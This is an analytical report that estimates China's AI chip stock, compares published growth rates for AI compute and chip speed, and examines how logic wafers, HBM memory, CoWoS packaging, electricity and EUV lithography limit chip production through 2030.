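*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, makes a rare comparison between a count of China's chips and a separate estimate of how much computing people use. Different writers produced the two figures and compared them only after finishing. Both figures were about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

Aqib Zakaria estimated China's supply by adding up the chips it had bought legally, smuggled in or made itself, and those that Chinese companies could use remotely in other countries. The legal imports come to about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. They include about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, though Zakaria points out that the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

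Smuggling is much harder to estimate. For 2024, Zakaria used an estimate from the think tank CNAS, with a median of 140,000 chips and a 90% interval of 17,500 to 780,000. His own simulation for 2025 gave a median of 312,000 H100e. Trade records give some support for smuggling on this scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the Nvidia prices given above, $3 billion would buy roughly 100,000 to 200,000 H100e, and this covers only one smuggling route.

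Legal imports and smuggling together make up about 0.9 million H100e. The other 1.9 million must come from domestic production and remote access. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei and Cambricon add up to about 0.75 million, which would leave more than 1 million H100e that Chinese companies use abroad. The world total already includes those chips, under the companies that designed them. Zakaria's 90% interval for the whole estimate is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

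Estimates of China's chips depend heavily on whether they include smuggled chips and computing abroad. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that excludes both, which puts Chinese companies at 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025. Adding Zakaria's figure for legal imports to Epoch AI's figures for Chinese production gives a similar total of about 1.2 million, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Zakaria took his import figures from Epoch AI. Including his figure for smuggled chips raises the total inside China to about 1.65 million, or 8% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a similar share from customs records, with about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ending up in China and 72% in the United States.

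Nick Corvino estimated that China needs 237,000 H100e running continuously to run AI models for users, including chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and surveillance. He assumed that chips doing this work are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number needed to about 431,000. Corvino considers surveillance and military uses the least certain part of the estimate.

Corvino calculated training differently because it comes in bursts. He started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised this by half, since he thinks Chinese developers have reasons to understate what they use. He then estimated how many such runs China's companies and state bodies carry out, added failed experiments and research, and reached about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If the training chips work for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each provides 2,336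 hours, so the total requires about 128,000 H100e.

That makes a minimum of about 558,000 H100e. To estimate China's total, Corvino divided this by 20%, the share of the fleet he assumes is in use. The result is 2.8 million H100e, four fifths of which would be in reserve, in transit, between tasks or not yet online. He based the 20% on conversations and on the range that others had proposed, and considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

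The calculation may also count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes spare capacity for chips that are busy only part of the time. If the 20% is the average share of all chips at work, as Corvino's description suggests, it should be applied only to the computing that actually runs. Averaged over the year, that would be 237,000 H100e for users plus about 34,000 for training, and dividing the total by 20% would lower the estimate to about 1.4 million.

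The match between the two results is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Corvino acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. His calculation makes it unlikely that the supply estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, but it cannot distinguish 2 million H100e from 4 million. It also tests only the figure for China, which is a small part of the world total.

### Which growth rate to use

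Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI computing power, and they measure different things.

| Growth per year | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3× (90% interval 2.2 to 2.5) | Nvidia's installed stock, after retirements | 2019 to early 2025 |
| 3.3× (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) | Capacity sold each quarter, five designers | 2022 to 2025 |
| About 6×, then about 2.5× | Capacity sold each quarter | 2023, then 2024 to 2026 |
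| 2.6× | Total capacity at 8 bits | One year, published in November 2026 |

The rate of 2.3 times covers a longer period, including several years before the boom that followed ChatGPT, and leaves out Google and the other designers. The rate stayed between 2.3 and 2.4 when Epoch AI tried average chip lives of three and nine years instead of five, and delays between sale and operation of one and six months instead of three. The estimated size of the stock varied much more, from 3e21 to 5e21 FLOP/s.

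The rate of 3.3 times a year comes from fitting a single exponential trend to both the surge of 2023 and the slower growth since, so it describes neither period well. It is also sensitive to which data are included. Fitting the same kind of trend to all 16 quarters in the January table gives about 3.4 times a year, but the first and last quarters are incomplete, and leaving them out raises the rate to 3.9. The table also includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, which makes growth look faster than it was. Epoch AI expected this to have little effect because it put the three below 10% of production at the time, but they account for about 25% of the table's capacity in the first quarter they appear. Fitting the trend to only Nvidia and Google over the complete quarters gives 3.6.

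The best starting point for a forecast is the growth rate of new capacity since 2024, which is 2.5 times a year. It is the most recent rate for sales and leaves out the surge of 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

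If sales grow 2.5 times a year, or about 1.26 times a quarter, they will rise from 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million in the first three quarters of 2026. Adding these to the 20.5 million sold by the end of 2025 gives a total of roughly 33 million H100e by the end of June 2026 and 42 million by the end of September. If installation takes about a quarter, roughly 33 million H100e will be operating in September.

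The projection can be checked against the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI reported in November. Epoch AI's sales records, with the correction for Amazon, put the stock at about 12 million H100e in mid-2025. If the stock grew 2.6-fold over the following year, it reached about 32 million in mid-2026, within 5% of the projection. The assumed growth rate of sales makes little difference over such a short time. The September total would be 40 million if sales doubled each year and 46 million if they grew 3.3-fold. The rate matters far more over several years. After three years, quarterly sales would have grown 8-fold at the lower rate and 36-fold at the higher one.

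## How much faster does each new chip get?

Published estimates suggest that new AI chips get about 1.35 to 1.6 times faster each year. After five years, a new chip would be 4.5 times as fast as today's at the lower rate and 10.5 times as fast at the higher one. The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things, and the right one depends on how a forecaster counts production.

### Why the estimates differ

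In Epoch AI's long-run trend, peak 16-bit speed grows by a factor of about 1.36 a year. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found growth by a factor of 1.62 a year, or a doubling every 1.43 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives a factor of 1.6 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 1.7, but covers only the chips in the largest machines.

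| Growth in 16-bit speed per year | Chips in the sample |
|---|---|
| 1.36× | About 170 devices of many kinds, from several makers (Epoch AI) |
| 1.62× | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) |
| 1.69× | Nvidia's best data-centre GPU of each year (Del Sozzo and colleagues) |
| 1.6× | Chips in 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up, 2019 to 2025 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) |

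Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their rate is higher than Epoch AI's. First, Epoch AI's sample includes many chips that AI developers rarely use. Second, the two analyses differ in how they treat Tensor Cores, the matrix units that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Epoch AI analysed ordinary and matrix arithmetic as separate series, so neither trend includes the jump from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined them by taking each chip's fastest available speed.

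Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and Tensor Cores a year later, and together these raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Spread evenly over the 18 years of the sample, a tenfold gain equals about 14% a year, which could account for most of the gap between the annual growth factors of 1.36 and 1.62. The combined series describes the past correctly, since buyers did get the extra speed. But Nvidia cannot introduce Tensor Cores a second time, so a forecaster might expect slower growth.

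Recent chips don't show that slowdown. Nvidia's A100, which already had Tensor Cores, shipped in June 2020 and counts as 0.32 H100e. The GB200, from late 2024, counts as 2.53. That is an eightfold gain in about four and a half years, or 1.6 times a year, with no change of number format. The sample in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also starts after Tensor Cores arrived. So growth of 1.6 times a year reasonably describes Nvidia's leading chips since 2019. But much of the latest gain came from putting more silicon in each chip.

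### Where the extra speed comes from

A new chip can be faster because its manufacturing process fits more transistors into the same area of silicon, or because it uses a larger area. The equipment that prints circuits can only expose a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's chips had nearly reached that limit. So for its Blackwell generation, Nvidia put two pieces of silicon, called dies, into one package and linked them to work as a single chip.

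Chips with more silicon usually use more power and cost more. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the power rating of Nvidia's best GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, while launch prices for the best GPUs rose by about 23% a year. If a company's electricity supply or budget is fixed, its total computing power therefore grows less with each generation than the speed of a single chip does.

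Designers can also make better use of the same transistors. The original Tensor Core multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in each clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Later versions handle larger matrices. In its latest chips, Nvidia has also cut back the hardware for 64-bit arithmetic, which some scientific computing needs but AI doesn't, leaving more room for matrix units.

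The remaining gain comes from shorter number formats. Unlike the others, it only helps developers who are willing to use them.

### From the H100 to Rubin

An H100 performs about 1e15 operations per second at 16 bits. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9e15 at 4 bits, which would be 2.25e15 at 16 bits if each halving of the bits doubles the speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a rating about 10% higher for the version in GB200 systems, which is how most buyers get the chip. That version therefore performs roughly 2.5e15 operations per second at 16 bits, or 2.5 times as many as an H100.

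In April 2025, Dean projected that Rubin would perform 6e15 operations per second at 16 bits. The Rubin figures below are provisional because they use this projection rather than a specification from Nvidia. Dean also estimated that Rubin would have 2.4 times as much silicon as an H100 and 1.2 times as much as a B200, which implies that a B200 has about twice as much as an H100.

| Step | Speed of the whole chip | Silicon area | Speed per unit of area |
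|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to B200 | 2.5× | 2.0× | 1.25× |
| B200 to Rubin (projected) | 2.4× | 1.2× | 2.0× |
| H100 to Rubin (projected) | 6× | 2.4× | 2.5× |

The gains in the two generations are similar but have different causes. Most of the B200's advantage over the H100 comes from its second die, since both chips use closely related processes from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. For Rubin, Dean expected most of the gain to come from a newer TSMC process, which would make the same area of chip about 1.7 times as fast. Other improvements would add about 10%.

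The annual rate of these gains depends on the dates chosen. Dean allowed three years between the H100 and Rubin, counting from 2024, when the H100 was in wide use. On that basis, speed per unit of area multiplies by about 1.35 each year. But the H100 first shipped in late 2022, and Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026. Over four years, the 2.5-fold gain in speed per unit of area is only about 1.26 times a year, and the sixfold gain for the whole chip is about 1.57 times a year.

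### How to avoid counting a gain twice

A factory that can process enough silicon each year for 1,000 H100s can make only 500 B200s, because each B200 needs twice as much silicon. Each B200 is worth 2.5 H100e, so switching to B200s raises the factory's annual output from 1,000 to 1,250 H100e.

A forecaster can reach this answer in two ways. One is to count chips: there are half as many, but each is 2.5 times as fast, and 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. The other is to count silicon area, which stays the same while the speed per unit of area becomes 1.25 times as high. Combining the constant area with the whole chip's 2.5-fold gain wrongly gives 2,500 H100e, twice the true figure, because part of that gain comes from using more silicon per chip, and the factory has no more silicon than before.

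With Rubin, the same factory could make about 417 chips worth 6 H100e each, for a total of 2,500 H100e. Multiplying the factory's output by six without accounting for the larger area of each chip would give 6,000. The same caution applies to packaging, the step that joins dies and memory into a finished chip, because a larger chip takes up more of a packaging line's capacity.

A modest difference in the rate compounds over several years. If the silicon area for AI chips grows 1.65-fold a year and speed per unit of area grows 1.35-fold, annual production of computing capacity grows 2.2-fold a year. Using 1.6, the rate for whole chips, instead of 1.35 would give 2.6-fold growth and overestimate annual production by a factor of about 1.7 after three years.

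Dean's rate of 1.35 per unit of silicon area is also close to Epoch AI's 1.36 for whole chips. But Epoch AI's rate is low because its sample is broad and it separates matrix arithmetic from ordinary arithmetic, not because it adjusts for die size. The match is therefore weak support for using 1.35 as a rate per unit of area.

Dies are also easy to confuse with chips. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell "GPUs" by October 2025. Epoch AI halved that to 3 million chips because Huang was counting the two dies in each package separately. At 2.53 H100e per package, 3 million chips come to about 7.6 million H100e. Giving each die the rating of a whole package would double that figure, and the error would equal more than a third of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

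A forecast based on spending needs the growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. New chips were also more expensive, so multiplying growth in spending by growth in performance per chip would again overstate the growth in total computing power.

### The average chip and the best chip

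A new chip raises the average speed of chips sold only as it replaces older ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 215,000 A100s and only 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022, when the H100 first appeared. These chips averaged 0.33 H100e each, a third of the speed of the H100, the best chip on sale.

Dividing Epoch AI's spending figures by its estimated prices gives a similar result for the next change of generation. In the first quarter of 2025, the average AI chip Nvidia sold was worth about 1.4 H100e, compared with 2.5 for a GB200. Nvidia was still selling many H100s and H200s, and the much slower H20. By the fourth quarter, almost everything it sold was Blackwell, and the average had reached 2.5.

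The average therefore rose by a factor of about 1.8 in three quarters, although the best chip's 8-bit speed didn't change. Over several generations, the average should grow about as fast as the best chip, with a lag of a year or two. Over a year or less, its growth depends mostly on how far buyers have moved to the new generation. This also explains why performance per dollar improved by only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

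A similar shift made Google's average TPU about 1.2 times as fast between the second and third quarters of 2026. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips in the third quarter, with twice the total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that quarter's shipments at roughly 800,000 chips and 2 million H100e, or 2.5 H100e per chip, so the second quarter's average was about 2.1.

A TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100e, so an average of 2.5 suggests that some of the chips were faster models, though the totals are rounded. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of a newer Google chip, the TPU 8i, that quarter. A gain of 1.2 times every quarter would more than double the average speed each year, which is well above any of the long-run rates, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that it will continue.

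### Shorter number formats

A developer can make each move to a shorter number format only once. After going from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4, only two halvings remain before each number is a single bit, and the format may become too imprecise for training long before then.

A one-time gain, such as a move to a shorter number format, can look like a steady trend over a short period. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7 times a year at 16 bits, but 3.0 times a year when measured in each system's fastest available format. The difference is about 11% a year, close to what a single doubling spread over six years would add. That part of the growth will end once developers stop moving to shorter formats.

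Nvidia mixes formats in the same way in its comparisons. A 2024 chart shows a thousandfold gain in eight years, in support of "Huang's law", the claim that Nvidia's chips improve much faster than ordinary processors. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the chart compares a 2016 chip at 16 bits with a B200 at 4 bits. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity. Removing a factor of four for the shorter format and a factor of two for sparsity leaves a gain of about 130 times. This lowers annual growth from 2.4 times to 1.8 times, which still includes the gain from introducing Tensor Cores.

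The right growth rate to use for chip speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's B300, the 2025 update of the B200, performs 14,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, about 1.6 times the B200's speed. At 8 bits, both chips reach 4,500 trillion. The B300 has more memory, but it gives a developer training at 8 bits no extra peak speed.

Epoch AI's estimate of performance per dollar appears to include this 4-bit gain. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, which gives the GB300 roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016. That ratio fits the GB300's 4-bit speed, because its 8-bit speed would give only about 130 times. Using the 8-bit speed would lower the average performance per dollar at the end of 2025 by about a fifth. Growth between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025 would then be about 30% a year instead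 of 40%.

Public information about the formats used in frontier training is incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes a shift from 32-bit to 16-bit formats, and a partial shift to 8-bit, between 2019 and 2025. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 16 bits, and Epoch AI understands that major developers now widely use 8-bit formats, but its database of notable models doesn't record the format of each training run. There is much less public evidence about 4-bit training at the frontier, so it is risky to assume a doubling in speed from it. Even a run described as 8-bit may keep some of its numbers in longer formats and gain less than a factor of two.

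In the formula for the training bound, the choice of format changes the peak speed of an H100 but not the number of H100e. A forecaster who doubles the peak speed for 8-bit training would count the gain twice by also including the change of format in the growth of the stock. H100e works less well as a unit at 4 bits, because the H100 has no 4-bit hardware. A B200 at 4 bits is about 4.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, the H100's fastest format, and a B300 at 4 bits is about 7 times as fast.

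### What peak speed leaves out

A chip reaches its peak speed only if data arrives fast enough. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its main memory, grew about 23% a year, while 16-bit speed grew 62%. If this continued, chips would spend a growing share of their time waiting for data.

The latest change of generation, from the H100 to the B200, was an exception, because memory bandwidth and computing speed grew by about the same factor. SemiAnalysis lists memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second for the H100 and 8 trillion for the B200, or 2.4 times as much. The B200's 16-bit speed, by its standalone rating, is about 2.3 times the H100's. Both chips can perform a little under 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to load one byte.

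The shortage of bandwidth matters most during inference, when a finished model is answering users. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing VC, explains that the chip has to load the model's active parameters from memory for each new token. When few users share the chip, it performs only one or two operations per byte loaded, so most of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

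In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to measure these differences. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, each request in Epoch AI's model has 262,000 tokens of earlier text stored in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on memory size and bandwidth, links between chips, and support for short number formats, as well as arithmetic speed.

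By this measure, the total capacity of all chips sold grew by a factor of 4.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 (90% interval: 4.2 to 5.1), while peak 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the inference capacity but half of the peak capacity. In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 can do eight times as much agentic inference as an H200, although its peak 8-bit speed is about 2.5 times as high.

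The index is a theoretical estimate, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. iXBT also reports that Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total inference capacity. The next step, from the GB300 to Rubin, should multiply inference capacity per chip by only about 2.2.

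The growth in the stock that matters for the largest possible training run is 2.6 times, not 4.6 times. Epoch AI considers H100e most accurate for training because training is usually limited by arithmetic rather than bandwidth. During training, a chip processes many tokens together, so it can use each parameter many times after loading it once.

Better memory and faster links can still help with training. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at each task, which is inference. Suppose a run on H200s spends 30% of its time generating attempts and the rest on ordinary training. If GB300s do the first part eight times as fast and the second part 2.5 times as fast, the whole run goes about 3.1 times as fast. The run still takes the same number of FLOP, so the extra gain counts in the formula as higher utilisation rather than a larger stock.

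## What limits the number of chips made each year?

Only a few companies can make the parts of a leading AI chip. TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and TSMC then joins the two. Building new factories and installing equipment for any of these stages takes many months, and often years, so a shortage at one stage can limit how many chips the whole industry makes.

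### Logic, memory and packaging

A logic wafer is a disc of silicon 300 mm across, on which TSMC prints dozens of processor dies. For AI chips, TSMC uses its advanced 3-nanometre (3 nm) and 5-nanometre (5 nm) processes. Some dies have defects, and Epoch AI estimates that 50% to 85% of dies are usable, with larger dies at the lower end.

The memory makers separately produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes as stacks of memory chips. In the last stage, packaging, TSMC uses a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) to place the dies and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory for a modern AI chip.

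Every chip needs all three inputs, so the scarcest one sets the output:

*chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging wafers × packages per wafer)*

Packaging yield multiplies the whole expression because a failed package usually ruins the dies and memory inside it. Suppose there are enough dies for 8 million chips, enough memory for 5 million and enough packaging for 6 million. Ignoring failures, the industry can make 5 million chips. Doubling packaging capacity would not increase output, but 20% more memory would raise it to 6 million, where packaging becomes the limit.

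Over a few months the limit is less strict, because companies can use up parts they bought earlier. The stages also happen weeks before the sale. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafers about ten weeks before the chip ships and starts packaging about eight weeks before.

### From packaging wafers to chips

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but analysts and the trade press estimate it in wafers per month. To convert these estimates into a number of chips, a forecaster needs to know how many packages fit on a wafer and what share of them work.

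Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 Nvidia sold about 3.8 million AI chips, mostly of the H100's generation, and used about 187,000 packaging wafers. That is roughly 20 packaged chips per wafer. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because Nvidia was growing and some of those wafers went into chips it sold in 2025.

Newer packages are larger. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* gives their sizes in reticles. One reticle is 858 mm², the largest area a lithography machine can print in one step. TSMC now mass-produces packages of 5.5 reticles, or about 4,700 mm², and reports that over 98% of them work. It plans packages of 9.5 reticles for 2027 and 14 for 2028.

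A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for at most 14 packages of 5.5 reticles. The real number is lower because the wafer is round and the packages are rectangular. If the packages are square and the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, 10 fit. The table applies the same method to the larger sizes, assuming 130,000 wafers a month (1.56 million a year) and a 98% yield for every size.

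| Package size | Limit by area | Square packages that fit | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 reticles | 14 | 10 | 15.3 million |
| 9.5 reticles | 8 | 5 | 7.6 million |
| 14 reticles | 5 | 3 | 4.6 million |

At the 2024 ratio of 20 chips per wafer, the same capacity would produce about 31 million chips. Larger packages reduce computing capacity much less than they reduce the number of chips, because each package contains more silicon. Going from 5.5 to 14 reticles reduces the number of packages by 70% but the total packaged area by only 24%, which is lost to wasted space at the edge of the wafer.

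Nvidia used about 377,000 packaging wafers in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. It sold about 8.9 million H100e. If its average chip was worth around 2 H100e, that was about 4.4 million chips, only 1.2 times as many as in 2024. One reason chip sales grew less than wafer use is that Blackwell packages are larger than the H100's, so fewer fit on a wafer. Another is that Nvidia ended the year with unsold chips, including about 700,000 H200s according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites.

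### Which stage has been scarce

At the end of 2023, TSMC could package only 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month. By the end of 2024 it had more than doubled that capacity, but packaging was still the main bottleneck. Memory was already tight, though less so. Epoch AI estimates the share of each input used by the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon).

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS packaging | Share of HBM |
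|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The shortage of packaging eased during 2025 as TSMC expanded, but memory became scarcer because new chips needed much more of it. An H200 has 141 GB of HBM and a B300 has 288 GB, so the memory for a million H200s is enough for only about 490,000 B300s. The four companies' share also rose because American export controls largely ended HBM sales to China at the end of 2024, which freed that supply for them. Epoch AI estimates that memory grew from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

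Logic dies limited production less than packaging and HBM did. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the four designers had used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. It later lowered the figures slightly, to 87% for packaging and 10% for logic. TSMC's advanced factories were busy, but most of their output went into phones, PCs and other products, so AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding other customers. They couldn't do the same for packaging and HBM, because AI chips already used almost all of the supply.

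By 2026 all three inputs were in short supply. Epoch AI reported in May that the three memory makers had effectively sold out, and expected the shortage to last through 2027. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

Logic has become scarcer partly because Rubin moves from TSMC's 5 nm family to 3 nm, where Apple is also a very large customer. TSMC's management was already calling its own wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI in January, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the company's quarterly call.

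### What TSMC and the memory makers are building

TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, a record for the company. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC expects to spend more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), an account of the company's October call, reports that TSMC will build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years.

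Several of those plants will make 3 nm chips. TSMC expects one in Tainan, Taiwan, to begin volume production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona to follow in the third quarter. A second Tainan plant and one in Japan should start in 2028. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, so the new 3 nm plants suggest unusually strong demand. TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, and expects its capacity for the newer 2 nm process to more than double in 2027.

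TSMC's latest 3 nm plant won't produce chips in volume until 2028, so most of the growth in output in 2027 has to come from projects already under way and better use of existing factories rather than from new orders.

Packaging can expand faster. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive. *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (东方财富网, 2026), which relays figures from the same Taiwanese trade press, reported that TSMC had planned for 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 but would exceed 130,000. The target for 2027 was about 200,000 a month, and optimists expected 240,000 to 260,000.

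TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*, published in September, cites Taiwanese press reports that capacity would reach 260,000 at the end of 2028, a year later than in more optimistic forecasts. None of these figures comes from TSMC, and forecasts for a year or more ahead have already changed considerably. Epoch AI's range for the end of 2026, for example, was 90,000 to 110,000.

Analysts expect Intel's rival packaging process, EMIB-T, to provide the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 wafers a month in 2028. TSMC's management has said that competing packaging would help it sell more logic wafers, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. That makes sense while packaging is scarce, but it also means that more packaging capacity would quickly strain the supply of wafers.

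Epoch AI cites reports that major buyers of memory have offered to fund new production lines at SK Hynix and the lithography machines for them. These offers are the clearest sign that buyers expect the memory makers' own expansion plans to fall short of demand.

### When electricity becomes the limit

Factories limit how much new computing capacity arrives each year, while electricity limits how much can run at once:

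*operating stock (H100e) ≤ power available for chips and servers (watts) ÷ power per H100e (watts)*

In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel estimated that America would add about 20 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in 2026. If a fifth of that goes to cooling and other equipment, the remaining 16 GW can run about 22 million H100e at the GB200's 720 watts per H100e. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, manufacturers will sell about 33 million H100e worldwide in 2026. If 72% of them go to the United States, the share Epoch AI found for earlier sales, America will need power for 24 million. The two figures are so close that either chips or power could be the limit in a given region.

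Suppose that chip sales grow 2.5 times again in 2027, bringing about 60 million H100e to America, but America adds only another 20 GW. Between the A100 and the GB200, the power needed per H100e fell by a factor of about 1.33 a year. If that continues, the new chips will need about 540 watts per H100e. The 16 GW could then run only 30 million of the 60 million, so power would be the limit even though the factories had expanded on schedule.

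Once power runs short, making more chips does little to increase the number in operation. Buyers can store the surplus, send it to countries with spare power or use it to replace older, less efficient chips. They would probably also cut their orders, so the shortage would eventually reduce chip production as well.

Sources disagree on how close that point is. In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to limit training before chips did. Patel thinks that expanding power in the United States won't be a problem. TSMC's management said in January 2026 that large cloud companies had begun planning their electricity supply five or six years earlier. In October Wei added that TSMC's own teams had checked on American data centres and their power supply, and that the results were good.

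TSMC has a strong reason to check carefully whether customers can plug in their chips, since its factories would sit idle if they could not. But its checks are weak evidence about 2029 or 2030, because they covered data centres that are already under construction or planned.

### Lithography or money

Patel expects ASML, the Dutch maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, to be the main constraint by 2030. TSMC and the memory makers use these machines to print the finest patterns on their most advanced chips. Kandek's (2026) notes on the interview include the figures behind this view. One gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 for memory. Printing them occupies about 3.5 EUV machines for a year.

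About 300 of these machines are in use. ASML ships about 70 a year and may ship a little over 100 a year by 2030. The world would then have roughly 700 machines. If all of them made parts for AI chips, they could support about 200 GW of new AI computing a year, at 3.5 machines per GW.

The number of machines is limited because ASML can increase production only slowly, whatever the price. AI companies could easily afford to pay more for them. In StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, a transcript of the interview, Patel says that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion and the 3.5 machines needed for it cost about $1.2 billion.

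The next table shows how soon the industry would reach 200 GW if sales of computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, power per H100e kept falling at its past rate, and each gigawatt still cost $50 billion.

| Year | Capacity sold (million H100e) | Power for new chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 24 GW | $1.2 trillion |
| 2027 | 83 | 45 GW | $2.2 trillion |
| 2028 | 206 | 84 GW | $4.2 trillion |
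| 2029 | 516 | 158 GW | $7.9 trillion |
| 2030 | 1,289 | 297 GW | $15 trillion |

The cost for 2026 is close to Patel's estimate of about $1 trillion in capital spending across the whole supply chain. On this path the industry would pass the lithography limit in 2030, which fits his view. If half of the machines were still used to make chips for phones, PCs and other products, it would reach the limit in 2029.

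But buyers would first have to find the money. By 2028, they would be spending about four times what Patel estimates for this year. Reaching the lithography limit, at 200 GW of new computing a year, would take $10 trillion a year, more than 15 times the $600 billion he discussed for Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft combined.

Whether buyers can raise that much depends on AI revenue. Patel calculated that Anthropic would need about four more gigawatts to bring in another $60 billion a year, or $15 billion per gigawatt. At that ratio, the 84 GW added in 2028 would have to bring in about $1.3 trillion of new revenue a year, even if none of it went to training. AI could bring in that much only if it took over a substantial amount of paid work.

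Lithography would be the main constraint in 2030 if AI revenue kept pace with spending. If it didn't, money would run short earlier, and factories might have spare capacity. Memory is the most likely limit until 2030, because Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027 and every gigawatt needs about three times as many memory wafers as 3 nm wafers.

### How fast the number of chips can grow

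Packaging gives the most direct estimate for the next two years. Averaging the capacity at the start and end of each year gives about 645,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, 1.2 million in 2026 and 2.0 to 2.3 million in 2027. Packaging supply therefore grows by a factor of about 1.9 in 2026 and 1.65 to 1.9 in 2027.

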